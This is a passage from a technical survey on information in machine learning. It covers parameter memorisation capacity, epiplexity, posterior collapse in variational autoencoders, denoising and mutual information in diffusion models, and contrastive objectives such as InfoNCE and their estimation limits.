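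Two adapters of almost the same size can hold different amounts of information. Tan and colleagues measured 3.06 bits per parameter for an adapter on the feed-forward layers of a small model and 2.03 for one on the attention layers. An adapter on an untrained network stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the network's outputs were too small to express a confident prediction. When one adjustable number was added to scale the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter.

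Basareh and colleagues report that the number of facts a transformer can hold grows exponentially with its width, and suggest that earlier studies underestimated capacity because they tuned too few settings and trained too briefly. But the exponential growth depends on which parameters one counts. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. The smallest model that learned it had 4,617 parameters in its layers. To hold all the facts, each of these would have to store about 150 bits, which is impossible for a 32-bit number. The other 99% of the model's parameters were in a table with a separate list of numbers for each entity, and this table grew with the dataset. When they count the table, they get about 2 bits per parameter.

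Each figure, including 3.6 bits per parameter, is the amount that one training method stored in one kind of model. A better method might store more, so 3.6 bits per parameter is not a universal constant.

### Generalising with room to spare

Song and Ye show that a model can generalise even when it still has room to memorise, contrary to what the results of Morris and colleagues might suggest. They trained transformers on half of all the division problems in arithmetic modulo a prime number, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. For the prime 113, memorising the 6,328 training answers takes about 43,000 bits, which by their estimate requires about 55,000 parameters.

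A model can generalise without first running out of capacity to memorise. Many models that had capacity to spare did well on new problems as soon as they had fitted the training problems, or even earlier. Only still larger models consistently showed a delay between fitting the training problems and doing well on new ones, which is called grokking.

Song and Ye explain this by whether a model learns the rule or memorises the examples faster. They measured how long each model took to learn the division rule and to memorise random labels with the same information content. Small models learned the rule faster, but memorisation sped up more with size, so beyond some size memorisation was faster. Across ten primes, the size at which the two times were equal ranked the primes in almost the same order as the size at which grokking began (a rank correlation of 0.988), although it was typically about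 48% larger. A model can generalise because it lacks the capacity to memorise, but it may also generalise because the rule is quicker to learn than the examples.

The training method also affects how much of the sample a model keeps. Tan and colleagues used two methods to train the same adapter to add three-digit numbers. Supervised fine-tuning showed it the correct answers, while GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, let the model try several answers and rewarded the correct ones. Both reached about 95% accuracy on new sums. To measure memorisation, the researchers compared how well each adapter compressed its 2,000 training answers and 2,000 unseen ones, correcting for differences in difficulty. Supervised fine-tuning had stored about 193 bits specific to the training answers, and GRPO about 57.

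The difference was larger for random secret codes hidden in the data of another task. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes, while GRPO stored none. GRPO can learn an answer only after the model has produced it, and the model almost never guessed a code. In these experiments, storing less about the sample did not make the model worse at the task.

### Epiplexity

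The split between process and sample also has a theoretical problem. If θ is a short program that generates a huge amount of data, I(θ;W) cannot exceed the length of that program. The rules of chess are short, but a program that has learned chess by playing against itself has megabytes of weights, which are clearly not filled with noise. The rules determine the best moves in principle, but no learner can compute all those moves in practice, so it has to learn something besides the rules.

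Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, take this into account by limiting the learner's computation. Among all programs P that can generate data and calculate their probabilities within a time T, they choose the one with the shortest total description:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\left\{|P| + E\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(D)}\right]\right\}$$

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to describe the data using that program. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, and the value of the other term for that program is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a learner with this much computation can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

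Random strings have high entropy and almost no epiplexity. A program gains nothing by memorising one string, because its code length is averaged over all the strings that could have occurred. A repeating pattern has little entropy or epiplexity. If a secure pseudorandom generator expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output's ordinary entropy is at most 256 bits. But for a learner that can't break the generator, the output has about a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity.

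No one can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods subtracts the final loss from the network's loss on each new sample during training, then adds up the differences. This sum is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss starts 2 bits per sample above its final value and falls in a straight line over a million samples, the estimate is a million bits.

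This is nearly the penalty in the Bayesian evidence, which was the total advantage of someone who knew w from the start, but with the finished network in place of the true w. A statistician choosing between models for a given dataset counts this total against a model. Finzi and colleagues count it in a dataset's favour because they are choosing between datasets for a given amount of computation, and the total indicates how much there was to learn.

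The estimate works only if the network predicts each sample before training on it, and if the finished network does no better on its training samples than on new ones. Otherwise the estimate would count memorisation as structure. There is also no guarantee that a program of the estimated length could run within the time limit. The other method avoids this problem by training a second network on samples generated by the first and adding up the divergences between their predictions. It is usually 2 to 10 times slower and gives estimates several times smaller, but it tends to rank datasets in a similar order.

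For data on which the loss falls as a power of the number of samples, the area has a simple form. If the loss exceeds its limit by (t/n₀)^(−β) after t samples, the area after n samples is

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,n_0^{\,\beta}\,n^{1-\beta}$$

With β = 0.3, for example, doubling the data increases the estimate by 62%. In a model with a fixed number of parameters, each doubling would add only half a bit per parameter. The estimated structure in natural data therefore grows much faster than it would if a small, fixed model could describe the data.

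Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of on/off cells that change according to a simple rule. They had networks predict the state of 64 cells after 48 steps. The starting row determines the answer, so the ordinary conditional entropy is zero for every rule and can't distinguish between them. The networks' results, however, differed greatly from rule to rule. Rule 15 was easy to predict and produced little of either quantity, rule 30 looked completely random, and rule 54 produced high epiplexity because its patterns were complicated but partly predictable.

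They also trained networks on chess games written with the final position either after the moves or before them. Both versions contain the same information, but putting the position first made the games harder to predict and gave higher epiplexity, presumably because the network had to infer how the position could have arisen. After further training, this network was clearly better than the other at judging which side was ahead and about equally good at solving chess puzzles.

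In a comparison of natural data, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail. Finzi and colleagues suggest that text's high epiplexity is one reason why training on it helps with so many other tasks. The ranking fits that idea, but three types of data are too few to rule out other explanations.

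*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) uses epiplexity to judge training data that a model generates for itself. Such data should be neither so simple that there is nothing to learn nor so hard that it looks random. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method of estimating epiplexity provides an easily computed signal for each batch of data, which a network would need to maximise epiplexity directly during training.

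High epiplexity doesn't mean that the structure is useful, as Finzi and colleagues stress. A network that has learned the patterns of rule 54 has learned a lot, but little of it may help with any other task. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore distinguishes two measures of what an agent has learned. When a benchmark specifies which facts about the environment matter, the measure is the mutual information between those facts and the agent's internal state. When those facts aren't accessible, the paper uses the length of the best program instead.

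## Do good generative models keep information in their latent variables?

A generative model's parameters store what it has learned from the whole dataset, while its latent variables describe one sample at a time. In independent component analysis and normalising flows, the latent variables keep all the information about the sample, because the mapping is invertible. Most latent-variable models have no such guarantee, and can fit the data very well even when their latent variables carry no information about the sample.

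### The variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is the recognition model q(x|y). It takes a sample y, such as an image, and gives the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian for each coordinate of the latent variable X, also called the code. The learner draws a value of X from these Gaussians and passes it to the decoder, p(y|x,w), which gives a probability distribution over images. The prior p(x) is usually a standard Gaussian. The learner uses the same encoder for every sample, so it doesn't have to search for a new posterior each time.

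Training adjusts both networks to raise the ELBO, which is again accuracy minus Bayesian surprise:

$$\text{ELBO} = E_Y E_{q(x|Y)}\left[\log p(Y|x,w)\right] - E_Y\,\mathrm{KL}\left[q(x|Y)\,\|\,p(x)\right]$$

Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, split the second term in two. Let q(x) be the averaged posterior, the distribution of codes one gets by encoding the whole dataset. For any sample and code,

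$$\log\frac{q(x|Y)}{p(x)} = \log\frac{q(x|Y)}{q(x)} + \log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Averaging over samples and their codes turns the first term on the right into mutual information and the second into a divergence:

$$E_Y\,\mathrm{KL}\left[q(x|Y)\,\|\,p(x)\right] = I(Y;X) + \mathrm{KL}\left[q(x)\,\|\,p(x)\right]$$

The average surprise of the parameters splits in the same way. The identity also explains why the first M-step in the lamp example lowered the surprise by only 0.003 bits. That step moved the prior to the averaged posterior, which removes the divergence but not the information.

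The ELBO therefore subtracts one nat for every nat of information in the code. But a more informative code usually raises the accuracy, so training doesn't necessarily remove the information. Hoffman and Johnson measured the terms, in nats per image, for a simple VAE trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits.

| Coordinates in the code | ELBO | Average surprise | Information | Divergence of averaged posterior from prior |
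|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −129.63 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | −88.95 | 19.17 | 10.82 | 8.35 |
| 20 | −87.45 | 20.2 | 10.67 | 9.53 |

Identifying one of 60,000 images takes log 60,000 ≈ 11.0 nats, so the larger codes almost single out the training image they came from. The measurement can't exceed this value however detailed the codes are, so it doesn't show how much information they would carry about an unlimited supply of digits.

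The quantity in the last column lowers the ELBO and brings no benefit. A prior equal to the averaged posterior would remove it without changing the encoder or the decoder, and Hoffman and Johnson concluded that better priors were the most promising way to raise the ELBO. Using the averaged posterior itself as the prior would take a lot of computation and could overfit.

### Posterior collapse

Information in the latent variables raises the accuracy only if the decoder cannot model the data as well without it. Suppose an image has two pixels, which are both black or both white with equal probability. The entropy of the data is 1 bit, so no model can have an average log-likelihood above −1 bit.

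If the decoder draws the two pixels independently given X, only X can coordinate them. When X carries the colour, the accuracy is 0 and the surprise is 1 bit, so the total is −1 bit. Without X, the decoder can only toss a separate coin for each pixel, and the total is −2 bits. An autoregressive decoder draws pixels one after another, and each draw can depend on the earlier ones. It can toss a coin for the first pixel, copy the result to the second, and ignore X. The accuracy is then −1 bit and the surprise is 0, so the total is again −1 bit.

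This failure is known as posterior collapse, because the encoder gives every input the same posterior, equal to the prior. Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoVAE*, show that it can be a global optimum. The ELBO equals

$$-H(Y) - \mathrm{KL}[\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model}] - E_Y\,\mathrm{KL}\left[q(x|Y)\,\|\,p(x|Y,w)\right]$$

If the decoder can reproduce the data distribution for every value of x, the first divergence is zero. The true posterior then equals the prior, which the encoder can match exactly, so the second divergence is also zero.

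In the two-pixel example the informative and the empty code score equally well. In practice the empty code often scores higher, because the ELBO subtracts any mismatch between the encoder and the posterior. An encoder limited to Gaussians can't match the complicated posterior of an informative code, but it can easily match the posterior of an empty code, which is just the prior. When Zhao and colleagues gave a VAE an autoregressive decoder called PixelCNN, a classifier that used the resulting codes to recognise digits did no better than random guessing.

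Besides a strong decoder, a high assumed noise level can make the code collapse. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a threshold for the noise that the decoder assumes. The code collapses when the noise variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance in the direction where the data vary most. In the earlier example of probabilistic principal component analysis, with data variances of 4 and 1, the latent variable carried 1 bit at the best noise variance of 1. If the noise variance is fixed at 2, it carries half a bit, and from 4 upwards it carries nothing, because noise can then account for all the variation. Better optimisation wouldn't help, since the empty code is then the best solution.

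### Equal ELBO, different codes

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, describe the choice between codes with two quantities from the theory of data compression. The rate R is the average surprise. The distortion D is minus the accuracy, so it measures how badly the decoder reconstructs the data from the code. Then

$$H(Y) - D \;\leq\; I(Y;X) \;\leq\; R, \qquad \text{ELBO} = -(D+R)$$

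The lower limit is the Barber-Agakov bound, applied to data and codes. The upper limit follows from Hoffman and Johnson's identity, in which the rate equals the information plus a divergence that can't be negative.

With networks of unlimited capacity, a model can reach any point on the line D + R = H(Y). At one end, the code holds all the information in the data and the decoder reconstructs the data perfectly, while at the other, the code is empty and the decoder models the data without it. The ELBO is the same along the line, so we can't use it to choose between points.

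In a first test, Alemi and colleagues generated data from a hidden variable with two values, one of which occurred 70% of the time. The noise left 0.5 nats of information about the hidden variable in each observation. A model trained on the ELBO reproduced the data distribution, but its code had a rate of only 0.0002 nats, and dozens of different starting points gave essentially the same result. They then trained the same model to minimise

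$$D + |R^* - R|$$

with a target rate R\* of 0.5 nats. This model also reproduced the data distribution. Its rate was 0.4999 nats, and its codes formed two clusters that matched the two hidden values. The target did come from knowing how the data were made, which nobody knows for real images.

They trained one architecture with an autoregressive decoder on MNIST at several values of β, the weight on the rate. The standard ELBO has β = 1. The table gives each model's results in nats.

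| β | Rate | Distortion | ELBO | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | −80.6 | Unrelated to the input |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | −80.3 | Usually the same digit, in a varying style |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | −128 | Same digit and style |
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | −161 | Almost pixel-perfect |

The first two models differ by only 0.3 nats in ELBO, and both generate convincing digits, but the first model could reconstruct an 8 as a 3. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, 14 models also had similar ELBOs, within 0.9 nats of one another, but their rates ranged from 0.0074 to 10.92 nats.

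The last two rows are further from the theory, which allows a high rate without any loss in ELBO. Alemi and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to priors that were too simple to match the distribution of detailed codes. Hoffman and Johnson found the same weakness.

### Putting the information back

Researchers had tried several remedies by then. In 2016, Samuel Bowman and colleagues started training with the weight on the surprise at 0 and gradually raised it to 1, so that the decoder could learn to use the code before the penalty took full effect. Others weakened the decoder. Others still added mutual information to the objective, which brought infomax directly into generative modelling.

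Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, did this for generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN has no encoder and no likelihood. A generator turns random noise into images, a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other. The generator may use its noise in any way, so single coordinates of the noise usually mean nothing. Chen and colleagues set aside a few coordinates as a code X and trained the generator to minimise

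$$\text{GAN loss} - \lambda\, I(X;Y)$$

where Y is the generated image. They replaced the information with the Barber-Agakov bound, using a third network that guesses the code from the image.

With a code of ten equally likely values on MNIST, the bound soon reached its maximum of log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, while an ordinary GAN made little use of the code. Chen and colleagues also added two continuous coordinates, which came to control the slant and width of the digits, while the ten values mostly corresponded to the ten digits. After someone matched each value to a digit, the code classified images with 5% error, although training had used no labels. The objective doesn't explain why the values corresponded to digits, because a code for ten different widths would also have carried 2.30 nats. They probably did so because varying the digit was the easiest way for the generator to produce ten distinguishable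 groups of realistic images.

Zhao and colleagues changed the VAE itself. With the average surprise split into its two parts, their InfoVAE objective is

$$\text{accuracy} - (1-\alpha)\,I(Y;X) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left[q(x)\,\|\,p(x)\right]$$

The ELBO has α = 0 and λ = 1. Setting α to 1 removes the penalty on information but still keeps the codes as a whole close to the prior, which is necessary for generating new images. The β weighting multiplies both penalties by the same number, so it can't relax one while tightening the other.

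The last divergence is hard to compute, so the most successful version replaced it with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares samples from two distributions. With the PixelCNN decoder, this version learned codes that were useful for recognising digits. The informative codes didn't reduce the likelihood here. The estimated negative log-likelihood was 80.76 nats per test image, slightly better than the 82.75 for the ELBO.

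The weight λ deals with the opposite failure. A VAE trained with the ELBO on only 500 images reconstructed them sharply but generated poor new ones, because it had spread the training images' codes far beyond the prior. With λ at 1,000, reconstructions and new images were of similar quality.

*Learning Representations by Maximizing Mutual Information in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) introduces InfoMax-VAE, a later method of the same kind. It is a VAE that estimates the mutual information between data and code during training and adds it to the objective. All such methods need a limit on the precision of a continuous code, because the information could otherwise grow without bound, as in a noiseless channel. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by keeping the encoder's variance from vanishing.

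None of this work settled the matter. Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, still describe the trade-off between reconstruction and regularisation as unsatisfactory. They define collapse separately for each region of the data and propose an extra loss that works with any architecture. *λ-VAE* (2026) proposes a remedy based on equalising variances. Most image generators now use diffusion models, which treat the latent variables differently.

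### Denoising error measures information

One can view a diffusion model, which starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, as a VAE with a fixed encoder. The latent variables are noisy copies of the data,

$$Y_\gamma = \sqrt{\gamma}\,Y + \text{noise}$$

where the noise is Gaussian with unit variance and γ is the signal-to-noise ratio. How much information Y_γ carries about Y depends only on the data and on γ. Training changes the denoiser, not the information, so posterior collapse can't happen. But the copies are as large as the data, and the one that generation starts from carries essentially no information about any image.

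In 2005, Dongning Guo, Shlomo Shamai and Sergio Verdú proved that this information has a simple connection to denoising:

$$\frac{d}{d\gamma}\,I(Y;Y_\gamma) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mmse}(\gamma)$$

Here mmse(γ) is the minimum mean squared error, which the best possible denoiser achieves, and the information is in nats. For a Gaussian variable with unit variance, the information is ½ log(1 + γ) and the minimum error is 1/(1 + γ), so the formula holds. The formula, known as the I-MMSE relation, also holds for every other distribution with finite variance.

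Adding up the information gained at all noise levels gives the entropy of discrete data:

$$H(Y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^\infty \text{mmse}(\gamma)\,d\gamma$$

For data with a density, the integral is infinite, as is the capacity of a noiseless channel, so one uses the difference from a Gaussian's error instead.

Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Diffusion*, extend the relation from averages to single samples. For discrete data, half the integral of the best denoiser's error on a sample y is exactly −log p(y). A trained denoiser is never quite optimal, so the same calculation with its average error gives an upper bound on the average of −log p(Y). Reducing the denoising error, with suitable weights on the noise levels, therefore raises a lower bound on the likelihood. The bound also allows several denoisers to be combined by using whichever has the lowest error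 at each noise level. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, such a combination needed 2.90 bits per colour value, compared with 2.94 for the best single model under the usual variational bound.

The same relation measures information about a particular feature F, such as a label or a caption:

$$\frac{d}{d\gamma}\,I(F;Y_\gamma) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{mmse}(\gamma) - \text{mmse}(\gamma\,|\,F)\right]$$

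The second error comes from a denoiser that is also given F. If F makes an image easier to denoise at some noise level, information about F becomes available at that level. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *MMG*, integrate the gap between the two errors over all noise levels to estimate mutual information in general, and report better results than with traditional estimators.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, applied a similar formula to single images and captions in the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. On a benchmark where a model picks the true caption from versions with rearranged words, they chose the caption with the most information about the image. This method answered 69.1% of the questions about relations between objects correctly, compared with 51.4% for OpenCLIP, which uses the same text encoder. The difference varied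 by relation, with accuracy rising from 44.9% to 84.1% for "wearing" but falling from 90% to 50% for "beneath". The estimate subtracts one imperfect denoiser's error from another's, so it can be too high or too low.

### Most of the information is fine detail

*On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (Premkumar, 2025) compares the information about labels with the total information a network must supply to turn noise into images. This total is approximately the divergence of the data distribution from the Gaussian noise. In models that work directly on pixels, the labels account for only about 1/1,000 to 1/10,000 of the total.

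The rest goes mostly into fine texture, where neighbouring pixels almost determine each other. Two Gaussian pixels share 1.2 bits if their correlation is 0.9, and 4.5 bits if it is 0.999. An image has a huge number of such pairs, while a label with ten possible values carries at most 3.3 bits.

To check which noise levels matter for the label, Premkumar trained an encoder to produce two codes for each MNIST digit, one to help the denoiser at low noise and the other to help it at higher noise. When the first code covered the lowest-noise tenth of the process, it showed almost no grouping by digit, while the second formed clear clusters, so the digit is determined before the model fills in the texture.

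*Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the total information measured in trained image models grows logarithmically with the number of training samples, and interprets this as a sign of efficient compression. Parameter information in a smooth model grows similarly, but the two quantities differ. Premkumar's total measures how far a distribution is from noise, so it can be large even for a distribution that the learner knew from the start.

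### Latent diffusion and learned tokenisers

These measurements help explain latent diffusion, the approach behind Stable Diffusion. An encoder compresses each image into a code, a smaller grid of numbers. A diffusion model learns the distribution of these codes, and a decoder turns new codes into images. Premkumar argues that latent diffusion works well because the decoder handles the texture, so the diffusion model only has to model the content.

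In terms of the ELBO, the diffusion model acts as a learned prior that comes to match the averaged posterior, as Hoffman and Johnson recommended. The encoder is trained before the diffusion model, so making the prior more powerful can't remove information from the code. Training in two stages avoids much of the collapse problem but doesn't solve it within a single objective.

Designers still have to choose the encoder, often called a tokeniser. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion*, trained the same type of diffusion model on raw pixels and on three kinds of code. They scored the generated images with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the images' statistics are closer to those of real images. They also used the I-MMSE relation to find when three features enter as the noise decreases: the object's class, a mask showing its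 position, and its edges.

| Representation | How the encoder was made | Best FID in 200 passes | Order in which features enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | No encoder | 78.51 | Mask before class |
| SDVAE | Trained to reconstruct images | 30.83 | Not in the order class, mask, edges |
| VAVAE | Also aligned with a pretrained vision model | 21.16 | Class first, then mask and edges together |
| RAE | Built on features of DINOv2, a pretrained vision model | 8.39 | Class, then mask, then edges |

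The clearer the order from general to specific, the better the model did for the same amount of training. Pan and colleagues don't claim that the order causes the improvement, and with four representations the pattern could be due to chance. FID also compares images by the features of a recognition network, which may favour codes built from similar features. The differences are still large. Both SDVAE and RAE have informative codes, so collapse can't explain the gap between them. It must depend on what the codes contain or how they arrange it.

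### How far likelihood and informative codes go together

Likelihood depends only on p(Y|w), which doesn't include the code. Maximizing it forces information into the code when the decoder can't represent some dependence in the data without it, as when the decoder models pixels independently. This is why Hoffman and Johnson's simple decoder produced codes that nearly identified each image, while PixelCNN produced empty ones. The connection between likelihood and the information in the code weakens as the decoder becomes more capable, and disappears with a perfect decoder.

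Even where the connection holds, likelihood is a poor measure of the useful information in the code. An MNIST image takes about 80 nats to describe, and at most 2.3 of those nats specify which digit it shows. The share is far smaller for photographs, so modelling texture slightly better can raise the likelihood more than knowing everything the pictures show.

Adding an infomax term keeps the latent code from being empty, usually without reducing the likelihood much, but it rewards information about texture and content equally. Limiting the code, setting a target rate or choosing a particular decoder can shift the balance between them only indirectly. In RAE, the features of DINOv2 determine which information is kept, and DINOv2 learned them without modeling the distribution of pixels.

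## What is gained by maximising information about a second view or a label?

Maximising information about the whole input is a weak goal, because any invertible mapping achieves it. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, give the example of a PNG file, which holds everything in the original image. A simple classifier would probably still do worse on the file's compressed bits than on the pixels. A learner can narrow the goal by maximising information about something else, such as a second view of the same scene or a label.

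### Two views of one surface

Suzanna Becker and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms* (1992) that different parts of the sensory input could provide training signals for each other, because they often have common causes. Two small networks, called modules, receive different parts of the input and learn to produce outputs that agree.

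Minimising the squared difference between the outputs usually makes both modules produce the same constant. The outputs have to agree closely relative to how much they vary. If the outputs are x and x′, and V is the variance over the training examples, a suitable measure is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{V(x+x')}{V(x-x')}$$

Suppose each output is the same Gaussian signal, with variance S, plus its own independent noise, with variance N. The ratio is then 1 + 2S/N, and the formula gives the information that the average of the two outputs carries about the signal. This is 2.1 bits when the outputs have a correlation of 0.9. Shrinking both outputs towards a constant no longer helps, because it reduces both variances by the same factor.

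Becker and Hinton tested the method on random-dot stereograms, which are pairs of images, one for each eye, in which the dots are shifted sideways from one image to the other by an amount that depends on depth. Either image alone looks like random dots. Each module received matching strips from the two images, and its neighbour received the adjacent strips. The dots differed from strip to strip but the depth hardly changed, so depth was the property their outputs could share. The modules learned to output depth, although nothing in the network represented a third dimension before training.

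In *Learning to Make Coherent Predictions in Domains with Discontinuities*, Becker and Hinton handle curved surfaces by comparing a module's output with a weighted sum of the outputs of two modules on each side. They report that for surfaces that followed cubic curves, the network learned weights of −0.147, 0.675, 0.656 and −0.131. The best weights for noise-free depths are −0.167, 0.667, 0.667 and −0.167. Becker and Hinton point out that Linsker's method is designed to capture as much of the input as possible, whereas theirs discards whatever is not coherent across space, such as the positions of individual dots.

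Agreement between modules doesn't determine how their outputs represent the shared information. In cybertronai's *Random-dot stereograms (Imax)*, a simplified re-implementation, the strips share only the shift. Over five runs, the modules' outputs had correlations of 0.89 to 0.94 with each other but only 0.58 to 0.80 with the shift. In one run they mainly encoded the shift's size and not its direction. The network failed to learn from raw pixels and succeeded only when given products of left and right pixels.

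### Predicting speech and image patches

If Y and Y′ are two views and X and X′ are codes computed from them separately, then

$$I(X;X') \leq I(Y;Y')$$

Processing can't create shared information, so the choice of views limits what the codes can have in common. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, used the past and future of a signal as the two views. An encoder turns each 10 milliseconds of speech into a code, and a second network summarises the codes so far into a context. The learner uses this context to pick out the true later codes from a set of alternatives. It doesn't have to reconstruct the sound, which would take much of its capacity.

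The system was trained on 100 hours of unlabelled speech, and a linear classifier was then trained on its contexts to recognise 41 speech sounds. The classifier was right 64.6% of the time, compared with 39.7% for standard acoustic features and 74.6% for the same network trained with labels. A classifier with one hidden layer reached 72.5%, so the contexts contained some information that a linear classifier could not use. A classifier trained on the contexts also identified the speaker from among 251 people with 97.4% accuracy.

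Accuracy depended heavily on how far ahead the system had to predict. With predictions up to 20 milliseconds ahead, it was 28.5%, hardly better than the 27.6% of an untrained network. It rose to 57.6% at 40 milliseconds and 64.6% at 120. Successive moments of sound are similar in many low-level ways, so the system can probably predict the very near future without recognising the speech sound.

*Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* (Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues, 2018) introduced Deep InfoMax, which applies a similar idea within one image. The encoder computes features for each patch and then summarises them in a single code. Training maximises the information between this code and the features of each patch, averaged over the patches. With 64 patches, a bit about noise in one patch adds only 1/64 of a bit to the average, while a bit present in every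 patch, such as whether the picture shows day or night, adds a whole bit. A code with limited capacity should therefore favour what the patches share. Hjelm and colleagues found that this local objective gave better codes for classification, while information about the whole image mattered more for reconstruction.

### InfoNCE and its ceiling

Van den Oord and colleagues called their training objective InfoNCE. The learner is given a code x and K candidates for its partner. One candidate, x′₁, comes from the same sample as x, and the others come from unrelated samples. A scoring function f, called the critic, rates each pair:

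$$I_{\text{NCE}} = E\left[\log\frac{e^{f(x,x'_1)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f(x,x'_k)}}\right]$$

This estimate is log K minus the usual loss for classifying the candidates. If the critic rates all candidates equally, the estimate is zero. If it is always certain and right, the estimate is log K. The numerator is one of the terms in the sum, so the fraction can't be larger than K. With 256 candidates, the estimate therefore can't exceed 8 bits, even if the views share hundreds of bits. Demonstrating 20 bits would take more than a million candidates.

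When the information is small, the bound can be tight. If two views share only a class with ten equally likely values, the true information is 3.32 bits. With the best critic, the estimate is 2.38 bits for 8 candidates and 3.30 bits for 256. Views of natural images usually share much more information. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) found in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that when the information is large, existing lower bounds of this type are either far too low or vary greatly from one set of samples to another.

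McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no cleverer estimator can fully escape the problem. Consider any method that turns N samples into a lower bound on the information, and that is correct at least 99% of the time whatever distribution the samples come from. For N of at least 50, its answer will be at most

$$2\ln N + 5$$

nats, with a probability of at least 96%. For a million samples this is about 47 bits. A guarantee of 100 bits would need more than 90 trillion samples.

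The proof relies on how rarely samples repeat. If 1,000 samples are all different, they might come from a distribution with unlimited entropy. But they would also all be different about 99.5% of the time if drawn from 100 million equally likely values, a distribution whose entropy is only 26.6 bits. A cautious method therefore can't rule out the lower entropy. The same limit applies to mutual information between discrete variables, because it never exceeds the entropy of either one. The proof extends to continuous variables by dividing them into bins.

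The theorem allows good estimates that rely on assumptions about the data, as some methods for neural recordings do, or that come without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies separately and subtracting them. The result may be too high or too low, but it can be meaningful even when the mutual information is large.

### Tighter bounds can give worse codes

A low ceiling on the estimate would matter little if raising the estimate reliably improved the codes, because training can increase the information that codes share without measuring it accurately. Tschannen and colleagues tested whether raising the estimate improves the codes, using images of handwritten digits split into top and bottom halves. They maximised an estimate of the information shared by the codes of the two halves, then measured how accurately a linear classifier recognised the digit from the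 code of the top half. The same classifier had an accuracy of about 85% on the raw pixels.

In one experiment, the encoders were normalising flows, which are invertible, so training could not change the true information between the codes. Yet both the estimate of that information and the classification accuracy rose during training. The researchers also trained a flow to make the digits hard to classify. Its codes were much worse for classification than raw pixels, although they too kept all the information in the images.

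Another experiment compared critics. A more flexible critic can give a tighter bound. With an estimator that does not have InfoNCE's ceiling, a neural network that took both codes together gave the highest estimate, but the codes learned with it were barely better than pixels. The simplest critic, which multiplies the two codes through a single matrix, gave the lowest estimate and the best codes.

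The choice of encoder also affected how useful the codes were. Tschannen and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the image, and a fully connected network to reach the same mutual information estimate. The convolutional network's codes were clearly better for recognising digits, although both networks reached about 94% accuracy when trained with labels.

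These were small experiments on half-digits, and a linear classifier measures only how easily one can read out the digit. But ease of use is much of what people want from a code, and mutual information does not measure it, as in Barlow's argument about learning.

Tschannen and colleagues propose that InfoNCE works for the same reason as metric learning, which places related items close together and unrelated ones further apart. Metric learning favours a simple measure of similarity and deliberately uses difficult unrelated examples. Van den Oord and colleagues had found that taking the wrong candidates from the same speaker raised accuracy slightly, from 64.6% to 65.5%, presumably because the model could no longer identify the right candidate by voice. Candidates chosen this way are not independent, so InfoNCE is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the mutual information.

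### InfoNCE as the likelihood of a model

If a loose bound works better than a tight one, something other than the information must be guiding the learner. Aitchison and Ganev (2021), in *InfoNCE is a Variational Autoencoder*, argue that it is a prior. They construct a latent-variable model with two observations, the views, and two latent variables, their codes. The model needs no decoder network. Its decoder comes from applying Bayes' theorem to the encoder and the true distribution of the data:

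$$p(y|x) = \frac{q(x|y)\,p_{\text{true}}(y)}{q(x)}$$

Here q(x) is the distribution of codes one gets by encoding real data. Substituting this decoder into the ELBO and averaging over pairs of views gives

$$\text{ELBO} = I(X;X') - \mathrm{KL}\left[q(x,x')\,\|\,p(x,x')\right] + \text{constant}$$

where q(x,x′) is the distribution of real pairs of codes, and p(x,x′) is the prior. The constant depends only on the data.

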